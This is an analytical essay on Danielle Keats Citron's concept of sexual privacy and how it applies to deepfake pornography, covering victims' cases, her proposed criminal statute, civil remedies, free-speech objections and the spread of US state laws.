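# Danielle Keats Citron on sexual privacy and deepfake pornography

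## What Citron means by sexual privacy and how a fake image violates it

Danielle Keats Citron is a law professor at the University of Virginia who has written about online abuse since the late 2000s. Her article "Cyber Civil Rights" (2009) presented online attacks on women and minorities as a matter of equal opportunity. In 2014 she published the book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* and, with the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, an early argument for making it a crime to post someone's nude photographs without consent. Citron is vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US nonprofit that works against image-based abuse and that, according to her UVA Law faculty page, took its name from the 2009 article.

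A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual or nude image or video of a real person, fabricated with software. When the technique spread in 2017 and 2018, people mostly used it to insert someone's face into existing pornography. In *Sexual Privacy* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2019), Citron argued that these videos belong in the same category as hidden bathroom cameras, blackmail over nude pictures and leaked photographs, because all of them invade a single interest. She complained that lawmakers had addressed such abuses one at a time and so had missed the size of the harm. Including fakes in this category requires some argument because, unlike hidden-camera footage, they do not record the victim's real body.

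### What the concept covers

Citron uses "sexual privacy" to mean the behaviours, expectations and choices that govern access to, and information about, a person's body, sexuality, gender and intimate life. It covers bedrooms and changing rooms, the parts of the body that people keep clothed in public, what lovers tell each other, and the decision whether to tell anyone that one is gay or transgender. Agreeing to one kind of access does not mean agreeing to others. A tenant who lets a handyman in to fix a leak has not agreed to a camera in the bathroom, and a woman who sends her partner a nude photograph has not agreed to anyone else seeing it. Not every invasion of privacy between partners is an invasion of sexual privacy. If a man writes his husband a note about having lunch with their son, and a colleague photographs it and posts it on Facebook, she thinks that invades his privacy but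 not his sexual privacy. It would invade his sexual privacy if the note described his sexual desires.

Citron calls sexual privacy both a descriptive and a normative concept. It refers to how people currently experience the norms around intimate life and to how they ought to experience them. The normative half is needed because a society's actual norms may be bad. Slaveholders in nineteenth-century America stripped and inspected the people they sold, and courts long treated wife-beating as a family matter. Under a purely descriptive concept, those victims had no sexual privacy, but Citron wants to say that others withheld privacy they were owed. For deepfakes, the normative half matters more than the descriptive half, since the technology was barely two years old when she wrote and people had few settled expectations about it.

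Citron also places sexual privacy at the "apex" of privacy values, though elsewhere in the article she more cautiously ranks it among the most significant of them. The ranking is meant to help resolve conflicts between privacy claims. If a man posts his ex-girlfriend's nude photographs under a pseudonym, she cannot sue him unless he loses his anonymity. Citron holds that the woman's interest clearly outweighs his. She does not think the ranking resolves every conflict. A man might show a sex tape to his therapy group without his partner's permission, and an investigation would then intrude on the confidentiality of therapy. In such a case, she asks courts to choose whatever lowers the total risk to privacy or does the most for vulnerable groups. In a published talk, *The Roots of Sexual Privacy*, Citron (2019) partly explained the priority she gives sexual privacy by saying that people need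 somewhere out of sight to experiment with who they are before they present themselves to others, much as actors need a backstage.

Citron bases the ranking on autonomy, intimacy and equality. Autonomy means deciding who sees one's body and who learns about one's sexual life. She links it to dignity because exposure can make others see a person as just genitals or a single act. Intimacy depends on privacy because couples grow close by telling each other things that could hurt them, and she borrows the legal philosopher Charles Fried's comparison of privacy to the oxygen that combustion needs. Equality matters because the invasions fall mostly on women, sexual minorities and nonwhite people, who lose work and standing as a result. One novelist told Citron that she had found secret recordings of her sexual encounters with her boyfriend on his computer, in a folder labelled "Indian Research",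 and had felt shamed both as a woman and as an Indian-American.

For Citron, an act invades sexual privacy if it does enough damage to any one of these values and concerns a subject she lists: intimate information, sexual expression, places where people undress, and nude bodies "or simulated nude bodies". The word "simulated" means the definition covers fakes, but justifying their inclusion takes a separate argument.

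Under this test she groups five digital abuses:

- Digital voyeurism is secret watching or recording. A Maryland rabbi used a camera in a clock radio to film 150 women undressing for a ritual bath.
- Up-skirt photographs carry the same practice into shops and trains. Appeals courts in Georgia and Massachusetts threw out convictions because the states' laws did not cover them.
- In sextortion, a perpetrator who has nude images threatens to release them unless the victim supplies more or performs sexual acts.
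- Nonconsensual pornography is the distribution of sexual images without the subject's consent. Holly Jacobs's former boyfriend put hers on hundreds of sites and sent them to her boss.
- Sexual deepfakes are the newest of the five.

Real cases often fall under more than one of these headings. One hotel employee filmed a guest in the shower, posted the video, demanded nude photographs and, when she refused, sent the video to her colleagues. This overlap is some reason to treat the abuses together, though a weaker one for fakes, whose makers need no access to the victim.

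### Why a fabricated image is more than a lie

*On the Genealogy of Intimate Digital Harm*, a review of Citron's later book in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that a deepfake reveals no intimate information about its subject, because the face often comes from public photographs and the body belongs to someone else. The reviewer agrees that the maker does wrong but thinks the wrong resembles defamation, the publication of a damaging falsehood, because the maker attributes to a woman an intimate life she does not have.

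Citron conceded in 2019 that a deepfake does not show the victim's own body. She argues that it still violates sexual privacy, because her definition covers choices as well as secrets, including the choice of whether and how to appear before others as a sexual being. A deepfake takes that choice away by giving a woman a sexual identity she had no part in making, under her own face and often her own name. In Citron's words, such videos "hijack people's sexual and intimate identities". Citron adds that people who have seen the video may see little else in the victim, even though what it shows is invented. The victim may fall silent, and she may lose work if the video turns up whenever somebody searches for her name.

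Much of this account rests on two cases. The first is that of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist who had written about corruption in Hindu nationalist politics. Her attackers began with forged tweets in which she seemed to support child rape and to hate Indians. A two-minute pornographic video with her face on another woman's body followed, and thousands of people shared it on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp. Strangers sent her snippets of it with demands for sex and threats of gang rape, while others circulated her address and telephone number. Ayyub wrote that she wanted to vomit when she first saw the video, and she understood it as an attempt to "break" her by presenting her as promiscuous. One aim was evidently to silence her, since one poster told her that this was what happened to people who wrote lies about Modi, India's prime minister. It is harder to say how much of her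 suffering came from the video itself and how much from the threats and the published address. The Michigan reviewer similarly argues that the maker of such a clip causes only part of the harm, and that the people who share it and harass its subject cause much of the rest.

Noelle Martin was an eighteen-year-old student in Australia when someone put pictures from her social-media profiles into images of people having sex. Videos followed. The material appeared with her name and home address, and a search for her name brought it up. The police told her they could do nothing, and she could not afford a lawyer. When she asked sites to take the material down, one operator offered to do so in return for real nude photographs of her. Martin said she felt "degraded" and "dehumanized". She later worked with the New South Wales Attorney General's office on a criminal law, since passed, that covers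 both real and fabricated images.

Citron's discussion of employment concerns search results like Martin's. She cites a Microsoft study of search results in general, in which nearly 80% of employers used them to make decisions about candidates, and the results had a negative effect in around 70% of cases. Her clearest example of a damaged career is Annie Seifullah, a New York school principal whom the city demoted and then suspended for a year without pay, but the photographs in that case were real. Citron's inference that fakes cause people to lose jobs is reasonable, but *Sexual Privacy* includes no measurement of it.

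### When everyone knows that the image is fake

Part of this argument weakens when viewers know the video is fake. An employer who knows this has less reason to hold the video against an applicant, although they might still do so to avoid embarrassment. The point about choice still holds, because even an openly labelled fake shows a woman's sexualised likeness to people she did not choose. Citron also says that people would need sexual privacy even in a world free of bigotry, where nobody thought worse of anyone for being seen naked. If the interest in sexual privacy does not depend on viewers' disapproval, it is hard to see why it should depend on whether they are fooled.

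Neither sexual privacy nor defamation covers every sexual deepfake. The Michigan reviewer describes one of the Twitch streamer QTCinderella that disappeared before it had circulated, but word got out that it had existed, and a flood of harassment followed. People who had heard about a deepfake had no reason to think that she had really made pornography. This is a problem for the reviewer's own proposal, because defamation requires a false statement and an acknowledged fake isn't one. Defamation works better for a fake of someone who has died, because their reputation can still suffer but they no longer have an intimate life to govern.

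Citron is not quite consistent about whether the harm of a deepfake depends on deceiving viewers. In *The Roots of Sexual Privacy*, she follows Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article proposed a legal right to privacy, in distinguishing defamation, which harms a person's standing with others, from a breach of privacy, which wounds the person inwardly. On that view, an image can violate privacy even when viewers know it is fake, although Warren and Brandeis's own example was a genuine family letter. Yet her 2022 book, as *On the Genealogy of Intimate Digital Harm* quotes it, explains the harm of deepfakes partly by the fact that "viewers believe that what they're seeing actually happened". And when Citron defends laws against deepfakes on free-speech grounds, she treats the videos as harmful lies.

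Only the argument from choice still applies when a fake is labelled as fake. But it protects control over one's sexual image, which is broader than privacy in the everyday sense and has no obvious limit, since even a crude drawing can present somebody sexually without consent. Citron asks whether the damage is significant enough in its context, which leaves others to decide where to draw the line. Her evidence on harm is mostly testimony, and she cites no research that compares labelled fakes with deceptive ones.

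### Who the targets are

*Sexual Privacy* says that most deepfake victims so far, and perhaps all, were female, but it gives no count. It bases this judgement on a Reddit forum with more than 100,000 users that featured celebrities such as Gal Gadot, the attacks on women like Ayyub, and men online who wanted videos of women they knew. One man had made his video from about 380 photographs taken from the social-media accounts of a girl he had gone to high school with.

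The figures Citron gives date from 2015 to 2018 and concern real images. In a 2016 survey by the Data & Society Research Institute, 2% of American internet users said that someone had posted a nude photograph of them, and 3% said that someone had threatened to. Among lesbian, gay and bisexual users, the figures were 7% and 15%. In a 2017 CCRI survey, women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to have suffered nonconsensual pornography or threats of it. The gap looks much wider in counts taken from revenge-porn sites. Women appeared in 378 of 396 posts on one site, and in another study they made up nearly 92% of the victims.

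These results are compatible because they count different things. A survey counts people, including those whose pictures were shared only by text message, while a site count covers what uploaders chose to post for an audience. Any headline percentage about deepfakes also needs to be checked for what it counts, since a share of the videos on pornographic sites is not a share of the people harmed.

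Men are victims too, and the Michigan reviewer cites Australian reports from 2022 of rising sexual extortion of young men. Citron's claim about gender is partly about severity. She argues that the same kind of image does more damage to a woman or a gay man because it evokes an existing stereotype of promiscuity. She supports this with scholarship on stereotypes and with individual cases, rather than a comparison of male and female victims.

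### Shame and hidden abuse

If much of the harm comes from stigma, protecting people from exposure might help keep that stigma alive. Citron cites the legal theorist Janet Halley's *Split Decisions* (2006) for this worry, and says she met it constantly when she presented her work with Franks. Some feminist scholars thought that calling for criminal penalties endorsed the view that women should be ashamed of their bodies. The worry has some historical basis, since early American privacy rulings reflected a paternalistic wish to keep "ladies" out of public view.

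Citron replies that the law would punish the person who takes the decision away, without implying anything against nudity. Breast-cancer survivors who publish photographs of their bodies, and performers who make queer pornography, are exercising sexual privacy in her sense because they chose to be seen. This reply works better for autonomy than for humiliation and lost jobs, which do depend on what other people find shameful. Citron accepts that for now the law has to deal with the discrimination that exists. Halley's worry may apply even more strongly to fakes, which show no part of the victim's body, and where some of the hurt must come from the association with pornography.

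Catharine MacKinnon objected to privacy itself. In *Feminism Unmodified* (1987) she argued that privacy in practice belonged to men, who were left undisturbed to "oppress women one at a time", and American courts had indeed invoked "family privacy" to shield husbands who beat their wives. Citron does not dispute this history, but she answers that the courts counted the husband's privacy and ignored the wife's. A battered wife was under scrutiny in her own home and had almost no control over her body, and a court that took sexual privacy seriously would have had to weigh that. Citron adds, following the philosopher Anita Allen, that nobody gives up on liberty because some people use it to do harm. Her reply is persuasive in principle, but it relies on judges to weigh both sides fairly, which they had failed to do for generations. That danger seems smaller in deepfake cases, because the maker's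 main competing privacy claim is to anonymity, which Citron has already ranked lower.

### From sexual to intimate privacy

Citron's later work broadened the concept and then renamed it. *Why Sexual Privacy Matters for Trust* (Citron, 2019) expanded on the value of intimacy. Citron describes a woman she calls Jane Smith, whose ex-husband used a spare key to hide a camera in her bedroom and sent footage of her with another man to her parents and members of her church. Smith told Citron that trusting anyone afterwards could seem foolhardy. The argument fits betrayal by a partner best, because a stranger who makes a deepfake from public photographs does not betray the victim's trust, even if the victim becomes warier of everyone.

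Citron (2021) next turned to companies. *A New Compact for Sexual Privacy* covers apps that log periods and fertility, sex toys that record their owners' use, data brokers, and sites devoted to nonconsensual and fabricated pornography. In it, she used "sexual privacy" and "intimate privacy" interchangeably and included sexual and reproductive health in the definition. American law treats the handling of such data mainly as a consumer-protection matter, which she thinks understates what is at stake.

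In *The Fight for Privacy* (2022), a book for general readers, Citron used the term "intimate privacy" and widened the definition to include health in general, people's thoughts and their close relationships. She now called it a civil right. The Michigan reviewer takes that label to mean chiefly that individuals should be able to sue. The label is also meant to change attitudes. *The Assault on Privacy*, a sponsored feature in The Chronicle of Higher Education that quotes Citron, argues that recognising the right would show victims that they matter and press companies to collect less intimate data. The new definition fits deepfakes slightly less well because, as quoted in *On the Genealogy of Intimate Digital Harm*, it refers to access and information but no longer mentions simulated bodies.

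Several of Citron's newest publications concern state power, including "Digital Authoritarianism" (2025) and "Selective Privacy as an Authoritarian Practice" (2026), both with Ari Ezra Waldman. Her work closest to the original concept of sexual privacy now links it to free speech. In a 2022 essay, she described preliminary findings from studies with Jonathon Penney and Alexis Shore that legal protection and platforms' protective policies build the trust victims need in order to speak, which would support her claim about silencing. *Intimate Privacy, Expressive Power, and Trust* (Citron, 2025), a keynote address, returned to the subject. In the same journal issue, Penney (2025) granted that scepticism about law's power to signal protection to victims had been warranted because proof had been lacking.

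## Citron's proposed penalties and lawsuits against people who make or share the images

Suppose a man copies a photograph that a woman took of herself, fully dressed, from her public profile. He runs it through a nudification tool, software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude or sexual image, and posts the result publicly, labelled as AI-generated. On Citron's account, he has invaded her sexual privacy because he made a choice about her sexual image that was hers to make. American law in 2019 gave her few remedies, and labelling the image as AI-generated removed some of those.

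### The claims available to her

Citron's *Sexual Privacy* reviews the possible lawsuits, and *Deep Fakes*, by Robert Chesney and Citron (2019), does the same for fabricated recordings of all kinds. Both articles deal mainly with fakes that fool people, so the points below about the label are inferences from what each legal claim requires.

The best-known privacy torts (civil wrongs for which a person can sue) do not help her. Intrusion on seclusion covers someone who offensively invades a private place or a person's private affairs, like the New Hampshire landlord who spied on a married couple in their bedroom. The man in the example entered no private space and looked only at a public profile. Public disclosure of private fact requires him to have revealed something true and private about her, but her face was already public and the software generated a fake body.

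Appropriation of identity seems closer to what he did, because he used her likeness without asking, but many states limit the tort to commercial uses, and he has earned nothing from the picture. Citron writes that the claim "might apply" to deepfakes, but in a later footnote she writes that it does not, because of the commercial-use limit.

Defamation and false light both depend on a false impression. To win a defamation case, a private person may need to show only that the defendant was careless about the truth of a damaging falsehood, while a public figure must prove that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. False light covers recklessly creating a harmful and false implication about someone. Both claims suit a deceptive deepfake, since its maker can hardly deny knowing it was fake. The man in the example, however, labeled the picture as fake. If somebody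 crops out the label and reposts the image, the woman depicted may have a case against that person, but her case against the man remains weak.

Her remaining claim is intentional infliction of emotional distress, which doesn't require a falsehood. She would have to prove that his conduct was extreme and outrageous and that he intentionally or recklessly caused her severe distress. Chesney and Citron think making and circulating a humiliating sexual deepfake would probably count as outrageous. The label doesn't obviously change that, so this is her best claim. He will say he meant it as a joke and that nobody was fooled.

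Because she took the photograph, she may also own the copyright in it. If a friend had taken it, the friend would normally own the copyright. If she does own it, she could send the platform a takedown request, and Section 230, the provision that shields online services from most liability for users' posts, does not block copyright claims. The man might argue that he had transformed the photograph enough to make it fair use, and in 2019 there was no record of how courts would treat that argument. Citron adds that some platforms ignore takedown requests because they know that victims can't afford to sue. Copyright is an odd remedy for a sexual wrong, and Citron herself says the harm has nothing to do with property.

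### Getting anything out of a lawsuit

A victim with a good legal claim may still be unable to find the maker of a deepfake or bring him to court. He may have posted it through software that hides his location, or he may live in a country that American courts can't reach. Even when victims can identify the maker, most can't afford a lawyer. Courts also generally expect plaintiffs to sue under their own names, which can draw new attention to the image. Lawyers who represent victims for free told Citron that their clients also dread handing over medical records and giving evidence across from their abuser.

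The defendant may also have no money to pay damages. In 2018 a victim of nonconsensual pornography won $6.4 million, but Citron reports that the victim was unlikely to recover much of it.

Criminal law avoids some of these problems. Prison can deter a man who has nothing to lose in a civil suit, and the police can trace suspects and seek extradition. But according to Chesney and Citron, state and local police often fail to pursue online abuse because they lack training, and only extreme cases are likely to get their attention. The existing offences also fit the example badly. Several states punish credible online impersonation, but that would not cover an openly labelled fake. Federal cyberstalking law carries a maximum of five years in prison. It might apply if the man used the image to intimidate her and could expect it to cause substantial distress, but a single post by a stranger may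 not meet those conditions.

### The draft in footnote 512

Citron proposed a new offence, which she drafted in footnote 512 of *Sexual Privacy*. It would punish anyone who knowingly photographs, films, records, digitally fabricates or discloses an intimate image, or who knowingly coerces someone else into doing so. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person shown did not consent and that a reasonable person would have expected privacy in the image. The maximum sentence would be five years, or perhaps ten. Citron offered the wording "just by way of suggestion" rather than as a finished bill, but it is the article's most exact statement of what she wanted.

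The list of acts covers all five abuses that Citron groups together. It includes coercion, which covers sextortion, and recording, which covers hidden cameras. Because the acts are joined by "or", fabricating an image would be an offence even if the maker never showed it to anyone. The man in the example would have committed the crime when he pressed the button, before he posted anything.

"Knowingly" means that the defendant must have been aware of what he was doing. The draft does not require that he wanted to hurt or harass the person pictured, which makes it easier to convict people who act for amusement or sexual gratification. It leaves unclear whether he must also have known that she did not consent, which would matter more for a stranger who finds the picture and shares it.

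Citron wanted these offences to be felonies. At the time, twenty-eight states treated nonconsensual pornography as a misdemeanour, and she argued that police neglect minor crimes and judges punish them lightly. When Holly Jacobs's former boyfriend claimed that someone had hacked him, prosecutors told her they could not justify a search warrant for a misdemeanour. In California, the model Dani Mathers secretly photographed a seventy-year-old woman in a gym shower, mocked her body on Snapchat and received community service but no jail time. These cases support Citron's claim about enforcement better than her claim about deterrence, for which she gives no data. The obvious objection to the draft is that it is too severe. A teenager who fabricates a nude picture of a classmate could face a felony charge even if he meant no harm and kept the picture to himself.

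Citron would add higher penalties for offenders who are motivated by bias, commit sextortion, or both record and distribute the images. The bias enhancement would recognise the harm to women and minorities as groups, but prosecutors would have to prove the motive. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* points out that some nudification sites cannot generate a naked man. This is some evidence about the market for these tools, but much weaker evidence of why a particular man targeted a particular woman.

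Citron says any such law should also exempt disclosures on matters of legitimate public concern, but the sample text omits this exemption. Judging by her discussion of the disclosure tort, it might protect someone who reveals that a politician still sends nude photographs to strangers after running for office on the claim of having stopped. It is harder to think of a fabricated nude that would qualify, although a crude satire of a head of state might.

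### Privacy in a picture that never existed

The requirement that a reasonable person would have expected privacy works well for a camera in a bathroom, but it causes trouble in the example. The woman published the original photograph, so a defence lawyer would say that she expected no privacy in it. If courts accepted this, the draft would not cover most fakes made from social-media pictures, the kind that Noelle Martin suffered.

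The draft's wording allows a better reading, because it refers to privacy in "the intimate image" and not in the source photograph. The woman in the photograph showed the public her face and clothes, and she could reasonably expect that nobody would show the public a nude version of her. This fits what Citron says about up-skirt photographs. She criticises courts for assuming that people give up their privacy when they go outdoors, and she praises a 1964 Alabama decision in favour of a woman whom a newspaper had photographed at a county fair as air jets lifted her dress. Being visible in public did not mean she had agreed to that exposure. By the same reasoning, a clothed photograph conceals the body as well as showing the person.

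But if everyone can expect privacy in nude images that other people invent, requiring an expectation of privacy adds almost nothing to the separate requirement that the person did not consent. Citron insists that a criminal law must give clear notice of what it prohibits, and a defendant could fairly complain that this one does not. Congress later avoided this problem in the Take It Down Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains, prosecutors must show an expectation of privacy when an image of an adult is authentic, but a lack of consent when it is a forgery.

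### Civil remedies and wider torts

For lawsuits, Citron started from the Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, proposed the act in 2018, and Mary Anne Franks led the drafting as its reporter. The act lets victims sue under a pseudonym and recover either their actual losses or statutory damages of up to $10,000, which they can claim without putting a figure on their losses. Courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees and issue injunctions.

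The uniform act deals with disclosure, and Citron wanted it to cover every invasion of sexual privacy, including fabrication. The woman in the example could then sue without proving a falsehood, a commercial motive or an entry into private space. The prospect of fees might persuade a lawyer to take her case. An injunction may help her more than damages, since a defendant with no money can still delete the images. Rosen (2025) notes in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* that getting the images off the internet is often what victims want most, and recommends anonymous filing and strict limits on what defendants can demand to see. None of these measures helps if nobody can identify the defendant.

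Citron also wanted judges to widen the existing privacy torts, which she argues developed in the wrong direction. In *De May v. Roberts* (1881), which she calls the first privacy case, a Michigan court sided with a woman whose doctor had brought a friend with no medical training to watch her give birth. The historian Jessica Lake found that most early privacy plaintiffs were women, many of whom objected to the use of their pictures in advertisements and films. In 1960, the legal scholar William Prosser sorted the cases into four torts, and courts have treated his categories as fixed ever since.

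Her specific proposals are mostly about true information. Courts usually reject a disclosure claim unless the defendant told a wide audience, but Citron would let people sue when the defendant told only their family or colleagues. She cites a Florida man who lost his case after a pastor told a congregation that the man was gay. His fiancée's father was in the congregation. She would also protect people's bodies in public places and allow claims for breach of confidence between lovers. These changes would do little for the victim in the deepfake example, because the man posted to everyone and broke no confidence. The early cases about advertisements are more useful to her, because those women complained that someone had used their likeness, whether or not he had revealed a secret. A court could return to that idea and stop limiting appropriation claims to commercial uses. *Sexual Privacy*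 does not work this out, but Citron mentions a joint project with the tort scholar Benjamin Zipursky on how the law might develop.

### One law for all the abuses

Citron sees some merit in passing a separate law for each new abuse, since legislatures can find out whether an approach works before extending it. She also thinks it was the right strategy in 2013 and 2014, when she and Franks first had to convince people that "revenge porn" was not the victim's fault, and a campaign for something as abstract as sexual privacy might have failed. By 2019 she believed the public was ready for the general idea of sexual privacy. Lawmakers have limited attention, and laws that need updating for every new device will fall behind as the problem shifts from one technology to another, such as from deepfakes to drones.

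This argument is strong on politics but less convincing on drafting. Footnote 512 applies the same conditions to very different acts, and the problem with expected privacy arises from applying a test designed for camera images to fabricated ones. A single statute with a separate section for fabrication would keep most of the benefits Citron wants.

Her other reason is that a comprehensive law would change attitudes. "Law is our teacher", she writes, and it can shape behaviour even when the authorities seldom enforce it. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, Citron and Penney (2019) give the example of laws that require people to clean up after their dogs. Officials rarely fine anyone, but most owners comply, partly because the law gives their neighbours the confidence to complain. Citron and Penney argue that a law against online abuse would also show victims that the public values their participation,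 so more of them would speak.

They support this with Penney's March 2015 survey of American internet users. He recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 1,212 of 1,296 responses. The survey was part of a broader study of what deters people online, and Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) describes its comparison of reactions to four hypothetical scenarios. One was a new law with tough civil and criminal penalties for posting material with intent to harass or intimidate.

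Of the respondents, 87% said that the law would have no impact on the time they spent online or would make them more likely to spend time there. The corresponding figures were 67% for sharing content they had made, 62% for speaking or writing about certain topics, and 56% for contributing to social networks. Citron and Penney conclude that such laws would encourage more than they would chill. But these percentages combine "no impact" with "more likely", so they can't show that the law would encourage anyone. As many as 44% might contribute less to social networks, and as many as 38% might speak or write less about certain topics. Also, 69% agreed that they would be more careful about what they said in some contexts, which Citron and Penney do not consider a bad thing.

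The comparison between women and men is better evidence for Citron and Penney's thesis. Women responded more favourably than men on three of the four measures, after adjustment for age, education, income and other factors. The exception was speaking about certain topics, which is arguably the measure closest to free speech. Even the favourable results show only that women differed from men, and they would look the same if the law deterred women less than men. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions to a law about harassment. The survey didn't cover sexual images, real or fabricated, and Citron and Penney accept that the extension to sexual privacy needs further research.

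### Free speech and the labelled fake

The American Civil Liberties Union has opposed laws against sharing intimate images without consent, arguing that they could deter legitimate expression. Citron thinks objections under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, are weak if the law is well drafted. Courts have mostly agreed with her about real images. In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), the Vermont Supreme Court upheld the state's law under strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling public interest by the least restrictive means. The court saw little constitutional difference between protecting nude images and protecting other private information, such as health data. It also found it persuasive that extreme invasions of privacy might fall outside the First Amendment altogether, but did not base its decision on that.

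By May 2025 the highest courts of six states had upheld such laws, most of them under strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service. Whether a law survives depends partly on how it is drafted. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals threw out a broad up-skirt law in 2014 but later upheld the state's law on intimate images. The laws that survived tend to require knowledge or intent and to make exceptions where the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy or where the image is a matter of public concern. The requirement of a reasonable expectation of privacy, which fits fakes poorly, is therefore one of the features that have helped these laws survive in court.

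For fakes, Citron relies on a different argument she developed with Chesney. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that falsity alone does not put speech outside the First Amendment. But all nine justices accepted that the government may regulate some harmful falsehoods. Chesney and Citron infer that a ban on all deepfakes would fail but that a narrow law against harmful ones could succeed. They compare such a law to the uncontroversial ban on impersonating public officials. Citron adds that whether a person really appeared in pornography is a checkable fact, so officials would have less room to punish opinions they dislike.

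This argument doesn't cover the man's picture if his label is clear, because he hasn't lied. It also doesn't cover someone who fabricates an image and never shows it to anybody. Citron's draft in footnote 512 would punish both of them. To defend all of it, she would need to argue that the state has a compelling interest in people's control over their sexual image, whatever viewers believe. Her theory of sexual privacy could support that argument, but her 2019 discussion of the First Amendment relies instead on the claim that the images deceive viewers.

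Franks and the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman come closer to what is needed when they argue, in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, that deepfakes injure dignity in a way that more speech cannot correct. A label is more speech, so on their view it would not cure the harm. Spivak (2019) takes the opposite position, that the First Amendment permits no regulation aimed at deepfakes, and would have victims rely on defamation, the privacy torts and the right of publicity, most of which fail in the example.

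Even her claim for emotional distress would face a First Amendment obstacle if she were famous. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Jerry Falwell, a well-known preacher, could not recover for distress over a labelled parody that described him having sex with his mother, because a public figure must show a false statement of fact. Her position is stronger than Falwell's because she is a private person and a nude picture of her is not commentary on anything.

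## How the model law and the statutes compare with her proposals

Before Citron drafted her own offence in 2019, she campaigned for several years with Mary Anne Franks and others for laws against sharing real nude images. The campaign began in 2012 with Holly Jacobs, whose former boyfriend had spread her photographs across the web. Lawyers and the police told Jacobs that this wasn't a crime. In UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, a conversation marking the tenth anniversary of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, Franks recalls that Jacobs found one of her law review articles and asked her to help change the law. Franks, who had never drafted a statute, put Jacobs in touch with Citron, and the initiative began work in 2013.

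Citron names Jacobs and Franks as its founders, while Franks (2021), in *Drafting an Effective “Revenge Porn” Law*, also includes Citron and the activist Charlotte Laws. Franks wrote the first model statute and posted it in February 2013 on Concurring Opinions, a legal blog to which Citron contributed. Readers accused her of hating free speech, and she refined the text in response. She and Citron then wrote "Criminalizing Revenge Porn" (2014), which Citron describes as the first law review article on the subject.

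Franks also wrote the federal bill, which she began with Representative Jackie Speier's office in 2013. Citron later worked on it with Speier's staff and on a Senate version with Senator Kamala Harris's staff. The House passed a version in 2021 as part of a larger bill, but in March 2024 there was still no federal law that specifically made it a crime to share a real intimate image without consent.

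### What the model law requires

The model law in Franks's 2021 guide makes it an offence to knowingly disclose, or threaten to disclose, an image that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or a sexual act. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the person had not consented, or consciously ignored the risk that she hadn't. Citron's draft leaves unclear whether they must prove this. The model law exempts images of voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings, and disclosures in the public interest, such as those made to report a crime or treat a patient.

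The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) treats a reasonable expectation of privacy as an optional element. According to a note in a shorter version of its text, the *CCRI Model State Law*, the phrase might create more ambiguity than it resolves, and it is a poor fit for cases of hacking and of sexual assaults filmed in public. Citron nevertheless made it a required element of her draft, where it causes the most trouble for cases involving fakes.

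Several legislatures also required proof that the defendant meant to hurt the victim. Utah's 2014 law applied only to people who intended to cause emotional distress or harm. Franks thinks such a requirement mistakes an invasion of privacy for a form of harassment. In CCRI's 2017 survey of 3,044 American adults who used social media, one in 20 admitted to sharing someone's intimate images without consent, and nearly 80% of them gave a motive other than hurting the victim. Only about 150 people admitted it, and they had reason to play down any malice. But Franks also cites many actual cases. California Highway Patrol officers made a "game" of passing around pictures from the phones of women suspected of drunk driving, and nursing-home workers posted images of naked patients on Snapchat for entertainment.

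Legislators often include a motive requirement because they think the First Amendment demands it, but Franks argues that the requirement can make a law more vulnerable. Courts struck down cyberbullying laws in New York and North Carolina, finding words like "harass" and "torment" too vague. If politicians insist on mentioning harm, she would want the test to be whether a reasonable person would have known that the disclosure would cause it.

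Neither version of the model law mentions fabricated images. Both refer to the intimate parts "of the person", so a defence lawyer could argue that a body generated by software doesn't count. CCRI has developed its position on fakes separately. It suggested the term "digital forgery" in 2019, and the NYU Engelberg Center reports that two law-clinic students helped it evaluate options for deepfake legislation in 2022–23. In *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, Franks (2024) told a House subcommittee that CCRI wants Congress, at a minimum, to provide criminal and civil penalties for intentionally distributing photo-realistic, sexually explicit material that appears to show a real, identifiable person, without that person's consent. This is narrower than Citron's draft because it covers only distribution.

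### The spread of state laws

Franks counts three states, New Jersey, Alaska and Texas, that had criminal laws prosecutors could apply directly to nonconsensual pornography before CCRI existed. Citron says there were six such laws when she and Franks started writing about the problem. The difference may reflect when each started counting, because the number was rising fast. Franks (2014) listed ten states by May of that year.

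In her 2019 article, Citron counted forty-two states and the District of Columbia with laws against nonconsensual pornography. By October 2021 Franks counted forty-eight states whose legislatures had passed such laws, although two of the bills still needed a governor's signature. In May 2025 South Carolina became the last state to make the practice a crime, according to the law firm C.A. Goldberg. Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States* also lists laws in all fifty states and the District by June 2025. CCRI advised the drafters in most states, and C.A. Goldberg also credits survivors and another group, MyOwn Image, with helping.

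Citron was less happy with the content of these laws. Most made the offence a misdemeanour, and many were narrow. Maryland's law covered only images posted on the internet, so a man could email a woman's nude photographs to her colleagues without breaking it. This omission is serious because nearly half the victims in CCRI's survey had their images spread by text message. Georgia's law applied only to electronic sharing that amounted to harassment or caused financial loss. Franks had worked with most of the interested state lawmakers, yet she told Citron in 2018 that many of the resulting laws were too narrow to do much good.

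Early state laws also dealt mainly with real images. In 2019, Virginia and California were among the first states to act against sexual deepfakes. Virginia relies on prosecutors, while California lets victims sue creators and distributors for damages and removal. New York's law on nonconsensual pornography now covers digitally created or altered images. By April 2025, thirty states had laws explicitly covering sexual deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*.

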